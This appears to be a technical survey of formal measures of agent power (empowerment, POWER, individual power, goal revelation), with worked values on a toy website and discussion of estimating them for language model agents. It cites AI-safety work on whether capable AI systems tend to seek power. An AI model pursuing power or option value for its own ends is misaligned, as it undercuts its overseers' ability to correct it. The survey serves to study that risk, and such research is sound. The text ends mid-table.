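# Estimating empowerment and option value in large and language-based environments

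## Three formal measures of power and their exact values in a small example

Empowerment and option value measure how much an agent could do from its current situation, whatever its goal turns out to be. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in its surroundings and picks actions, such as a bacterium, a robot, a chess program, or a language model agent. A language model agent is a language model that acts in several steps, reading text from its surroundings and responding with actions such as clicks or calls to other software.

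The idea has two main roots. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) sought a single quantity to stand in for the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, since each gives its owner more options. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, came to the subject from AI safety and wanted a definition of power exact enough to prove theorems about whether capable AI systems would tend to seek it. More recently, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, proposed empowerment as a complement to benchmarks in testing, because measuring it takes no hand-written goals.

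In a world with a dozen states, a person can compute these quantities exactly by hand, but on a working website they can only estimate them. To judge an estimate, they need to know what the exact value would mean.

### States, policies and values

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, which models a world as states, actions and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks an action in each state.

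A reward function $R$ represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. At each step, the agent receives the reward of its current state. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore adds up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can obtain from state $s$ for a given reward function.

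In this example, an agent may be on any of four web pages. Every click leads to an end page, where the agent stays permanently.

- Logged-out page: four buttons. One opens a help page and the other three all open the same error page.
- Logged-in page: four buttons, which open four different pages.
- Advert page: four buttons. Each shows one of eight adverts at random, with equal odds, whatever the agent clicks.
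- Coin-toss page: two buttons. Each is a fair toss between two pages of its own, so there are four possible end pages in all.

On a real site, the underlying state (how the world is, including what the server has stored) can differ from the observation (the text or image the agent sees). In this example, each page is one state and looks different from every other page, so the agent can tell which state it is in from the observation.

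### Counting reachable states

The crudest measure would be the number of buttons. Othello players use a similar measure called mobility, the number of moves open to a player, and it works well as a rule of thumb. But counting buttons gives the logged-out and logged-in pages the same score of 4, although three of the buttons on the logged-out page do the same thing. Klyubin and colleagues did not use this measure for that reason, and because one action can have several results.

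Counting outcomes fixes the first fault. The reachable-state count is the number of different states an agent can reach within a given number of steps, called the horizon. Excluding the starting page, the counts are 2 for the logged-out page, 4 for the logged-in page, 8 for the advert page and 4 for the coin-toss page. A longer horizon does not change these counts, because the agent is stuck after its first click.

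The second fault remains. The count does not depend on probabilities, so the advert page scores highest, even though a visitor there has no control over what appears.

### Empowerment

To deal with chance, Klyubin and colleagues turned to information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before one observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair draw among eight adverts has 3 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none. Conditional entropy, $H(X|Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains on average once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. For an action $A$ and the later state $S'$:

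$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'|A)$$

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, interprets the two terms as variety and control. The first is large when many different outcomes occur, and the second is small when the agent's choice of action determines which outcome occurs. An agent needs both variety and control to score well.

The value still depends on how often the agent presses each button. On the logged-out page, an agent that presses all four equally often lands on the help page a quarter of the time, and the mutual information is 0.81 bits. If it pressed the help button half the time it would get 1 bit. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the best case, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

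$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)$$

Engineers call this maximum channel capacity, the most information a sender can get through a noisy line. Here the action is the message and the world is the line.

Taking the maximum over action distributions can change the value substantially. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of a state with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one outcome and the last to another. If the agent chooses uniformly among the actions, the mutual information between action and outcome is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is one bit, because the agent can choose between two distinct outcomes.

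For horizons longer than one step, the input is a sequence of $n$ actions and the output is the state after the last one. The standard version is "open-loop", meaning the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance and carries it out without observing the states along the way. Klyubin and colleagues also defined the output as what the agent's own sensors read, so influence the agent cannot perceive is not counted. This makes no difference in the four-page example, because every end page is visible and distinct.

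On the logged-out and logged-in pages, each button has one certain result, so $H(S'|A)$ is zero and empowerment is the maximum of $H(S')$, which is reached when all reachable pages are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state in *Empowerment* that in any deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. It is therefore $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit on the logged-out page and $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits on the logged-in page.

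On the advert page, uncertainty about the advert is 3 bits, and it is still 3 bits once we know which button was clicked, so empowerment is 0. On the coin-toss page, an agent that uses both buttons equally often is equally likely to reach each of the four end pages, so uncertainty about the end page is 2 bits. Knowing which button was clicked reduces this to 1 bit, because only the coin toss is still unknown. The difference is 1 bit, which is the most a choice between two buttons can convey, so empowerment is 1 bit.

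Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of an effective number of successor states, so raising 2 to the power of each empowerment value makes it directly comparable with the plain count. This gives 2, 4, 1 and 2 effective outcomes, compared with plain counts of 2, 4, 8 and 4.

### POWER and option value

The previous two measures don't involve goals. Turner and colleagues start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function, and the optimal value measures how well the agent can do at that goal. The average optimal value is the mean of these optimal values over a distribution of reward functions.

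As a measure of power this average has two defects. It includes the reward of the present state, which the agent receives no matter what it does. It also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the logged-out page itself carries a reward of 1/2 on average, its average optimal value is 6.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 66.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, though nothing about the choices on it has changed. Turner and colleagues therefore subtract the present reward and rescale. They write the result in capitals:

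$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

The expectation is over reward functions. For the four pages, let each end page have an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that lands on an end page with reward $r$ collects $\gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \gamma r/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front of the expectation cancels the $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the result is the expected reward of the best button, averaged over reward functions, and does not depend on the discount rate.

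For pages with deterministic outcomes, POWER is the mean of the largest of $n$ uniform draws, where $n$ is the number of end pages to choose from. The chance that all $n$ draws fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so this mean is $n/(n+1)$. POWER is 2/3 for the logged-out page, which has two end pages, and 4/5 for the logged-in page, which has four. On the advert page, every button has the same expected reward, the average of all eight, so the choice makes no difference and POWER is 1/2.

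The coin-toss page takes a little more work. Each button is worth the average of two uniform draws. The chance $F(x)$ that such an average is at most $x$ equals $2x^2$ for $x$ up to 1/2, and $1-2(1-x)^2$ above that. The better of the two buttons is at most $x$ with probability $F(x)^2$, so its mean is

$$1 - \int_0^1 F(x)^2\,dx = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{40} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{40}\right) = \frac{37}{60} \approx 0.617$$

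An agent with no influence would still get 1/2 here, the average reward of a random page. Any value above 1/2 comes from having a choice. This extra value is 0.3 on the logged-in page, about 0.17 on the logged-out page, about 0.12 on the coin-toss page, and zero among the adverts.

Economists use "option value" to mean the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. POWER measures this for an agent in a Markov decision process, as the average value of its open choices while its goal is still undecided. Option value matters in practice because a robot's designers may write down the wrong reward function, and the robot may break something irreparably before they correct it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, tried penalising an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, hoping that an agent that stays able to pursue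 random goals also stays able to pursue the right one.

Turner and colleagues state explicitly that POWER depends on which goals go into the average. With a distribution that always puts reward 1 on the help page and 0 everywhere else, the logged-out page would have POWER 1 and the logged-in page 0. The example uses uniform, independent rewards, which amounts to having no idea what the agent will want.

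### Three rankings of the same pages

| Page | Buttons | Reachable-state count | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out | 4 | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Logged-in | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 4/5 = 0.800 |
| Advert | 4 | 8 | 0 bits | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| Coin-toss | 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 37/60 ≈ 0.617 |

The advert page ranks first by count and last by the other two measures because the count includes states that chance can produce, whether or not the agent influences which one occurs.

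The logged-out and coin-toss pages have equal empowerment, because each offers two options that an observer could always tell apart afterwards. The coin-toss page has the higher count, 4 to 2, but the lower POWER. Each of its buttons averages two rewards, and averages lie closer together than single draws, so choosing the better button gains less. Empowerment doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on whether outcomes can be told apart, not on how much better one may be than another.

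Even with no estimation error, the measures in this example agree on which page gives the agent the most power only if we exclude the count, and they still rank the other pages differently.

### Finding a capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

On these pages, one can guess the best way to choose buttons. Guessing no longer works when the outcomes of different actions partly overlap. The standard method is then an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut proposed independently in 1972. It takes the probability $p(s'|a)$ of every later state after every action as input, and it goes as follows.

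1. Give every action the same probability. Other starting points work too, but Salge and colleagues warn against giving any action probability zero, since the algorithm can never raise it again.
2. With the current action probabilities, work out how likely each later state is overall, $p(s')$.
3. For each action, compute how far its outcomes stand out from that overall mix, in bits: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|a)\,\log_2\,[\,p(s'|a)/p(s')\,]$.
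4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1.
5. Recompute $d(a)$ and average it over the actions, using their new probabilities. This average is the current estimate of the capacity. Go back to step 2 until the estimate barely moves.

On the logged-out page, the four buttons each start with probability 1/4, so the help page has probability 1/4 and the error page 3/4. The help button has $d = \log_2 4 = 2$ bits, and each error button has $d = \log_2(4/3)$, about 0.42 bits. Step 4 multiplies the help button's probability by 4 and each error button's by 4/3. After rescaling, the help button has probability 1/2 and each error button 1/6. The two end pages are now equally likely, every button has $d = 1$ bit, and the estimate reaches the capacity after one round. In effect, the algorithm treats the three duplicate buttons as a single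 option and splits that option's probability among them.

In noisy worlds, the calculation usually takes many rounds and gives an approximate result. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) points out that even for a channel that flips each bit with a fixed probability, the capacity is in general a transcendental number. A program that stops after finitely many steps therefore cannot return it exactly. This error is harmless because at every round the capacity lies between the average of $d(a)$ and the largest $d(a)$, so one can stop as soon as the two are close enough.

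Over longer horizons, the recipe applies to plans instead of single actions, and reweighting them matters more. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states, one of which is a trap with no way out. From one of the other two, most of the 32 possible five-step plans end in the trap. An agent that picks among all 32 with equal probability has only 1.14 effective outcomes, which is close to having no choice. The maximising distribution gives 2 effective outcomes, the same as for a single step.

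### Finding optimal values with value iteration

POWER needs $V^*$, and the textbook way to obtain it is value iteration. The method works backward from an arbitrary end point, as *Decision Processes*, in Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, explains. Let $V_k(s)$ be the best total obtainable with $k$ stages to go. Start with any $V_0$, say zero everywhere, and update every state in turn:

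$$V_{k+1}(s) = R(s) + \gamma\,\max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_k(s')$$

A state's new value is its reward plus the discounted average of the current values of the states the best action might lead to.

Suppose the help page has reward 0.3, the error page 0.6 and the logged-out page 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. After the first sweep, each page's value equals its reward. In the second, the error page's value rises to 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14, and the logged-out page, whose best move is to the error page, gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After the third sweep, these two values are about 1.63 and 1.03. They converge to 6 and 5.4, and after 45 sweeps all three pages are within one percent of their final values. Multiplying 5.4 by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 1/9 here, gives 0.6, the reward of the better end page.

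All of that is for a single reward function, but POWER is an average over the whole distribution of reward functions. We could calculate that average with an integral for the four pages, but in larger worlds it is more practical to estimate it by drawing reward functions at random and solving each.

### Why exact computation stops scaling

Value iteration stores one number per state and goes through every state in each sweep. Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* that classical methods of this kind are practical for up to a few million states. The taxi problem, a common test case that Jung and colleagues use, has 500 states.

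A website easily exceeds the limit. Suppose a small shop stores thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a customer, such as whether an item is in the basket or a notification is on. That makes $2^{30}$ underlying states, about a billion, which is hundreds of times too many. The number is far larger if the state is the text of the page. With 500 tokens to a page (tokens are the pieces of words that language models read) and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{500}$ possible pages, roughly $10^{2349}$. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only two continuations made sense at each position, about $3 \times 10^{150}$ pages would remain, many of them different wordings of the same state.

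Another problem with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is that it assigns a probability to every plan, and there are $N^n$ plans for $N$ actions per step and a horizon of $n$ steps. Empowerment can stay small even as the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, with five moves per step, there are 3,125 five-step plans. Empowerment across the maze ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the plans lead to between 11 and 46 squares, depending on the starting position. In a deterministic maze, one can count the reachable squares instead of considering every plan, but this doesn't work with noise.

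On a web page with 50 clickable elements, there are about 310 million possible plans of five clicks and about $10^{17}$ of ten clicks. In the version of the algorithm that Jung and colleagues use for continuous states, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of plans. For ten clicks, that is about $10^{34}$ operations per round, not counting the random samples that each comparison needs. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, one round for one starting page would take about 300 billion years. If the agent can type, even a single action has too many possibilities to enumerate, because there are about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens.

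As Mohamed and Rezende (2015) observe in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the exact methods also take the transition probabilities as given, but these are generally unknown for a complex environment. Measuring them by trying each of the 310 million five-click plans ten times, at one second per try, would take about 99 years. The site would also have to return to the same starting state after every try and not change in the meantime.

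Exact values can therefore be computed only in small environments like the two Song and colleagues used to check their estimator: a 5-by-5 grid and a Tower of Hanoi puzzle whose four disks have 81 possible arrangements.

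## Choosing which quantity to estimate

Two correct measurements of the same agent in the same situation can differ more than tenfold, depending on which quantity is estimated. Jung and colleagues describe a state with 100 actions, 99 of which are duplicates of each other. The mutual information for an agent that picks uniformly is about 0.05 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the capacity, which describes what the situation permits rather than what a random agent does with it, is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

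### What a situation permits and what an agent does with it

Jung and colleagues use this case to argue for capacity. Their agents had no policy yet, so any distribution over actions would have been arbitrary, and a uniform one would count 99 duplicates of one action as 99 separate actions. The argument no longer applies once there is a working agent, because the agent's own policy supplies the distribution.

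Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, call the resulting quantity effective empowerment: the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent in fact follows. They estimate it for a human whom an AI assistant is helping. The basic term is

$$I(A_t; S^+ \mid s_t)$$

where $A_t$ is the action taken in state $s_t$ and $S^+$ is the state some random number of steps later. Each further step is less likely than the one before by a factor of $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ the later state lies about ten steps ahead on average. Myers and colleagues add these terms up over a run, with discounting. Song and colleagues average them over the states the agent visits. An agent with a steady 0.2 bits at every step therefore scores 2 bits by one convention and 0.2 by the other, and anyone comparing published figures has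 to check which convention applies.

The main reason to estimate effective empowerment is practical. Logs of an agent's behaviour are samples from its own policy, and they contain little about what a cleverer policy could have done. However, the estimate depends on both the agent's ability and the environment's structure. Song and colleagues found that it changed when they added boxes to a grid or disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and also when they kept the puzzle the same and changed the agent's prompt, memory or underlying model. A fall in effective empowerment could therefore mean that the agent got worse or that the environment got harder. Where the capacity can be computed, comparing it with effective empowerment helps to separate these explanations.

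An agent that is doing well can also have low effective empowerment. Suppose an agent on the logged-in page always wants its order history and always opens it. Its action never varies and so carries no information, which makes its effective empowerment zero. If an evaluator instead assigns it one of the four pages at random each time, the same skill yields 2 bits. An agent that clicks at random on the logged-in page also scores 2 bits, because effective empowerment does not distinguish actions that vary with the agent's goals from actions that vary at random. A report of effective empowerment should therefore state what goals the agent had while the evaluator collected the data.

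### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

The standard open-loop form of empowerment assumes that an agent fixes its plan in advance, so over several steps it can badly understate the control of an agent that looks before it acts. Suppose that clicking "continue" opens one of two versions of a form, with equal odds. In one version the left button submits the form and the right button cancels it, and in the other the buttons are swapped. An agent that commits in advance to "continue, then left" submits the form half the time, and so does one that commits to "continue, then right", so open-loop empowerment over the final state is 0 bits. An agent that reads the form before choosing a button can submit or cancel at will, which gives it 1 bit.

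Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a version that allows reactions. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already showed:

$$I(A \to \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

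Here $\xi$ is the whole trajectory of states over $T$ steps. The maximum of this sum over all policies, including reactive ones, is never below the fixed-plan value. It also counts more as influence, because the output now includes the intermediate states as well as the final one. Opening a page on the first step and opening it on the third produce different trajectories, even if the agent ends in the same state.

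The reactive version better describes the situation of a language model agent that reads the screen after every click. The fixed-plan version is useful mainly for comparison with the older literature.

### Reliability and goals

A user on the logged-out page can open either of its end pages with certainty, but a user on the coin-toss page can't reach any particular end page with probability above one half. Empowerment is 1 bit on both pages despite this difference in reliability, whereas POWER is lower on the coin-toss page.

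In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of the ability to attain goals, and they base their own measure on goals. They designed it for AI systems meant to preserve the power of the people around them, but the formula for one person applies to any agent whose behaviour we can model.

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. The attainment capability $C_g(s)$ is the discounted probability that the agent would reach such a state from $s$ if it were pursuing $g$. It equals 1 if $s$ is already in the set. Otherwise it is $\gamma$ times the expected capability at the next state, or 0 if the process has ended. What they call individual power is then

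$$\mathcal{P}(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

with an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1. They derive this form from seven axioms:

- Only the collection of attainment capabilities matters, whichever goals they belong to.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.
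- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting all capabilities by the same factor leaves every ranking as it was.
- For two independent games played side by side, with pairs of goals, the powers add.

The first four conditions force the measure to be an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. The fifth makes each term convex, so certainty of reaching one goal counts for more than a 50% chance of reaching each of two. The sixth restricts each term to a power of $C_g$. The seventh makes the increasing function a logarithm. Capabilities multiply across independent games, so the sums multiply too, and a logarithm turns that product into addition.

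The fifth axiom is the most open to dispute. It expresses a preference for reliability over breadth. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Someone who valued having many long shots could reject this axiom. The strength of the preference depends on $\zeta$, for which Heitzig and Potham recommend 2.

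The four example pages show the effect if each end page is a goal, the agent pursues goals perfectly and there is no discounting. At $\zeta = 1$, individual power equals empowerment on every page, with 1 bit logged out, 2 bits logged in, 0 among the adverts and 1 on the coin-toss page. At $\zeta = 2$, the logged-out and logged-in pages, which involve no chance, keep their values, while the coin-toss page falls to $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ and the advert page to $\log_2(8 \times \tfrac1{64}) = -3$ bits. Each bit of uncertainty left after the click lowers power by one bit. The advert page's value is negative because the goals leave out the starting page. Heitzig and Potham's general definition requires every state to belong to some goal, which keeps individual power at or above zero, but they drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment.

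They prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment under four conditions: the agent makes a single choice, each goal is a single outcome, $\zeta$ is 1, and the agent always takes the action most likely to attain its goal. They find the highest probability that any action gives each outcome, and call the sum of these probabilities $Z$. Dividing the probabilities by $Z$ gives a reference distribution $q$. No action gives an outcome more than its highest probability, so no action's outcome distribution can diverge from $q$ by more than $\log_2 Z$ bits. Mutual information is never more than the average divergence from a fixed reference distribution, so empowerment, which is the channel capacity, is at most $\log_2 Z$. This is individual power at $\zeta = 1$.

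Individual power and empowerment can differ when different actions can lead to the same outcome. Suppose a page has two buttons, each meant to open a different end page, and each button opens the wrong one 10% of the time. Individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85$ bits, but empowerment is only 0.53 bits, because an observer who sees the end page can't be sure which button the user pressed.

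Relaxing the conditions can reverse the inequality. For example, with $\zeta = 2$, the coin-toss page has 0 bits of individual power and 1 bit of empowerment. Heitzig and Potham only conjecture a similar inequality for choices over several steps.

The inequality can also fail for an agent that makes mistakes. If an agent on the logged-in page hits the button it wants half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time, every goal has a capability of 1/2, and individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is 1 bit. Empowerment is still 2 bits because it is defined for the best possible use of the buttons and doesn't include a model of the agent pressing them.

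The choice of quantity matters when the estimate is used to design an interface. A common model of imperfect choice is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. For a menu in which every option leads to a different outcome, Heitzig and Potham find that individual power peaks at about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the peak is at 19 options, where individual power is 2.4 bits. At 100 options, individual power falls to 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits.

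### What the trajectory reveals about the goal

Estimating individual power requires a list of goals and a model of how the agent pursues each one, but estimating empowerment requires neither. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the mutual information $I(G;\xi \mid s)$ between the agent's goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$ that follows from state $s$. It measures how many bits an observer of the whole trajectory would learn, on average, about the agent's goal. With $N$ equally likely goals, it is at most $\log_2 N$.

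Their main theorem puts four numbers in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s)$$

The term on the right is empowerment in its reactive form. The term next to it is the directed information that the agent's actual behaviour generates, averaged over its goals, which is a reactive quantity related to effective empowerment. This directed information cannot exceed empowerment because empowerment is a maximum over policies that include the agent's behaviour. Goal revelation cannot exceed the directed information because the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

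The floor $B$ comes from attainment. If no trajectory can satisfy two goals, an observer can guess the goal by checking which one the trajectory satisfied. The guess is wrong with probability at most $e = 1 - \frac1N\sum_g C_g^{\zeta}$. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how uncertain a mostly successful guesser can be, then gives

$$B = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. $B$ is zero if $e$ is no better than the error rate of blind guessing.

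The floor $B$ increases with individual power but is not the same quantity. On the page with the two unreliable buttons, individual power at $\zeta = 1$ is 0.85 bits, which exceeds the empowerment of 0.53 bits, whereas $B$ is exactly 0.53 bits. All four quantities in the chain are equal on this page if the user pursues each end page equally often and always presses the correct button for it.

The gaps between these quantities generally close under different conditions. Floor and revelation both equal $\log_2 N$ when the agent can attain every goal with certainty. Revelation equals directed information when the agent's goal is the only source of randomness in its behaviour. Directed information equals empowerment only when the mix of goals uses the available actions in the proportions that maximise directed information. For a person with a few goals in a rich environment, directed information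 will normally be far below empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how large that last gap can be. In one of their constructions, a robot can give a person access either to four rooms, which are the person's four possible goals, or to a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. The person has three steps. With the switches, there are eight distinguishable moves at each step (flip one of seven switches, or wait), so empowerment is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. With the rooms, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times or wait throughout, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher with the switches, even though they let the person achieve none of the goals. It is also higher when only final states are counted, since the board allows 64 patterns (6 bits) and the rooms allow 5 positions (2.3 bits).

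Revelation has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure whether people get the goal they request. If an interface delivers each of two goals with 90% reliability and otherwise fails in a way that does not depend on the goal, revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires it so that each request delivers the other goal, both attainment capabilities fall from 0.9 to zero, but revelation stays at 0.9 bits because the outcome identifies the request as well as before.

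Because these cases were designed, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drew 1,000 random one-step environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes that served as the goals. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same top state only 2% of the time, so their comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for revelation. The measures are reasonable substitutes for one another in random environments, but these environments contain no equivalent of the switchboard or the rewired interface, and real software may contain both.

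Someone with interaction logs can also bound revelation from below without modelling what the agent would do under other goals. The bound needs the fraction $p$ of episodes that satisfy the goal pursued and the average number $k$ of goals that an episode satisfies, intended or not. With $N$ equally likely goals, revelation is at least

$$p\log_2\frac{p}{k/N} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-k/N}$$

With eight goals, a 90% success rate and one goal satisfied per episode on average, the bound is 2.25 of a possible 3 bits. It is also positive for an agent that does worse than chance, so one should report it with the success rate.

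### Does effective empowerment predict reward?

Those who use effective empowerment as a measure of capability usually want it to say something about success. Myers and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}$ is the discounted sum of effective empowerment over a run, $J$ is the human's average value over a distribution of reward functions, and $e$ is here the base of natural logarithms. If the theorem applies, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. Song and colleagues cite the theorem as the inspiration for their hypothesis that empowerment tracks the general capability of language model agents.

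The theorem assumes that reward functions are uniformly distributed, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. It also assumes that every state is reachable, that the human is Boltzmann-rational with parameter $\beta$, and that the discount rate is "sufficiently large", meaning close enough to 1, with no threshold given.

Uniform rewards describe most software poorly, because nearly all of its states interest no one. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction term. The discount rate causes a deeper problem. A key step in the proof is that, with policies fixed, as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the later state lies so far in the future that it no longer depends on what the agent does now.

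The direct influence of a single action, which is what most people mean by empowerment, disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the limit where the theorem holds. Suppose the end pages behind the logged-in page are no longer permanent, and at every step after arrival there is a 10% chance that the session resets and the user starts again with the same habits. A click can affect the later state only if no reset has come in between, which has probability $(1-\gamma)/(1-0.9\gamma)$. The click is worth at most 2 bits, so its effective empowerment is at most 1.05 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.18 bits at 0.99 and 0.02 bits at 0.999.

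In the limit, the first click and the distant state can remain linked only through the user's goal. A user who prefers the order history opens it now and will probably open it again after each reset, so the first click predicts the distant state without causing it. The proof bounds the information that actions carry about the reward function, which is closer to goal revelation than to control. Even the link through the goal weakens if values stay between 0 and 1, as the proof requires. On the resetting site, one click then makes less difference to the total as $\gamma$ rises, so the clicks of a user with a fixed $\beta$ become closer to random.

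The reachability assumption is also too weak for the proof. Myers and colleagues assume that every state has a positive probability of being the later state, starting from the initial one. The original logged-in page, with its permanent end pages, meets that condition if the starting page counts as reached. But the first click there has permanent effects, so the proof's step about the distant future fails, and the inequality can fail with it. Averaged over reward functions, a user with $\beta = 1$ presses the four buttons equally often, and effective empowerment approaches 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The left side of the inequality is then about 1.18, while the right side is at most $1/e \approx 0.37$ because $J$ cannot exceed 1. The proof needs a world in which the effects of every action eventually disappear, but many of the actions that matter most for power, such as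 deleting a database, have permanent effects.

For a single action and an ordinary horizon, the theorem doesn't guarantee a link between empowerment and reward, so the case for one has to rest on experiments. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to raise the effective empowerment of a simulated human partner. It reached an average score of 91, against 69 for an assistant that acted at random. Song and colleagues also treat the link as a hypothesis, and test it by correlating empowerment with reward.

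### Why no measure ranks every pair of situations

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that no measure can settle all comparisons between situations so that an agent with unknown goals would usually prefer the higher-scoring one. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. A ranking of situations is instrumentally convergent if such an agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations, and equally likely to choose either when they rank equally. With three or more possible outcomes, no ranking that covers every pair of situations has this property.

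His proof compares two kinds of control, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the veto situation, the agent rules out one outcome and chance picks among the other three with equal probability. In the boost situation, the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the others have a probability of 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Which situation a random agent is more likely to choose depends on how common each type of agent is, and we can't infer that from not knowing the agent's goals.

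The measures in this literature rank the veto and the boost differently. Empowerment is higher for the veto, at 0.42 bits against 0.21. Individual power is higher for the boost, at 1 bit against 0.42 with $\zeta = 1$ and at 0 against −1.17 with $\zeta = 2$. POWER with independent uniform rewards is 0.6 for both.

Even when the measures agree, they may not predict which option an agent will prefer. Empowerment, individual power and POWER all rank the logged-in page above the advert page. Suppose an agent wants just one of the twelve end pages behind them, each equally likely. Two times in three, the page it wants is an advert, and the agent prefers the advert page, where it has a one-in-eight chance of success, to the logged-in page, where it has none. Yet the average success rate is still higher from the logged-in page, at 1/3 against 1/12. An average over goals measures how well an agent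 would do, so it can favour a different option from the one that most goals favour.

Some pairs of situations can still be ranked safely. Tarsney shows that if one situation lets an agent bring about everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the set of things the agent can bring about in the first situation extends the other set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so these orderings leave most pairs unranked. The main exception is a situation that offers nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a situation is attractive under almost any goal.

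The distribution of goals is therefore part of the result, because changing it can reverse the ranking. A report of POWER is incomplete without its reward distribution, as is a report of individual power without its list of goals. Empowerment requires no such list, but it still ranks one above the other in pairs like the veto and the boost.

| Question asked | Quantity that answers it |
|---|---|
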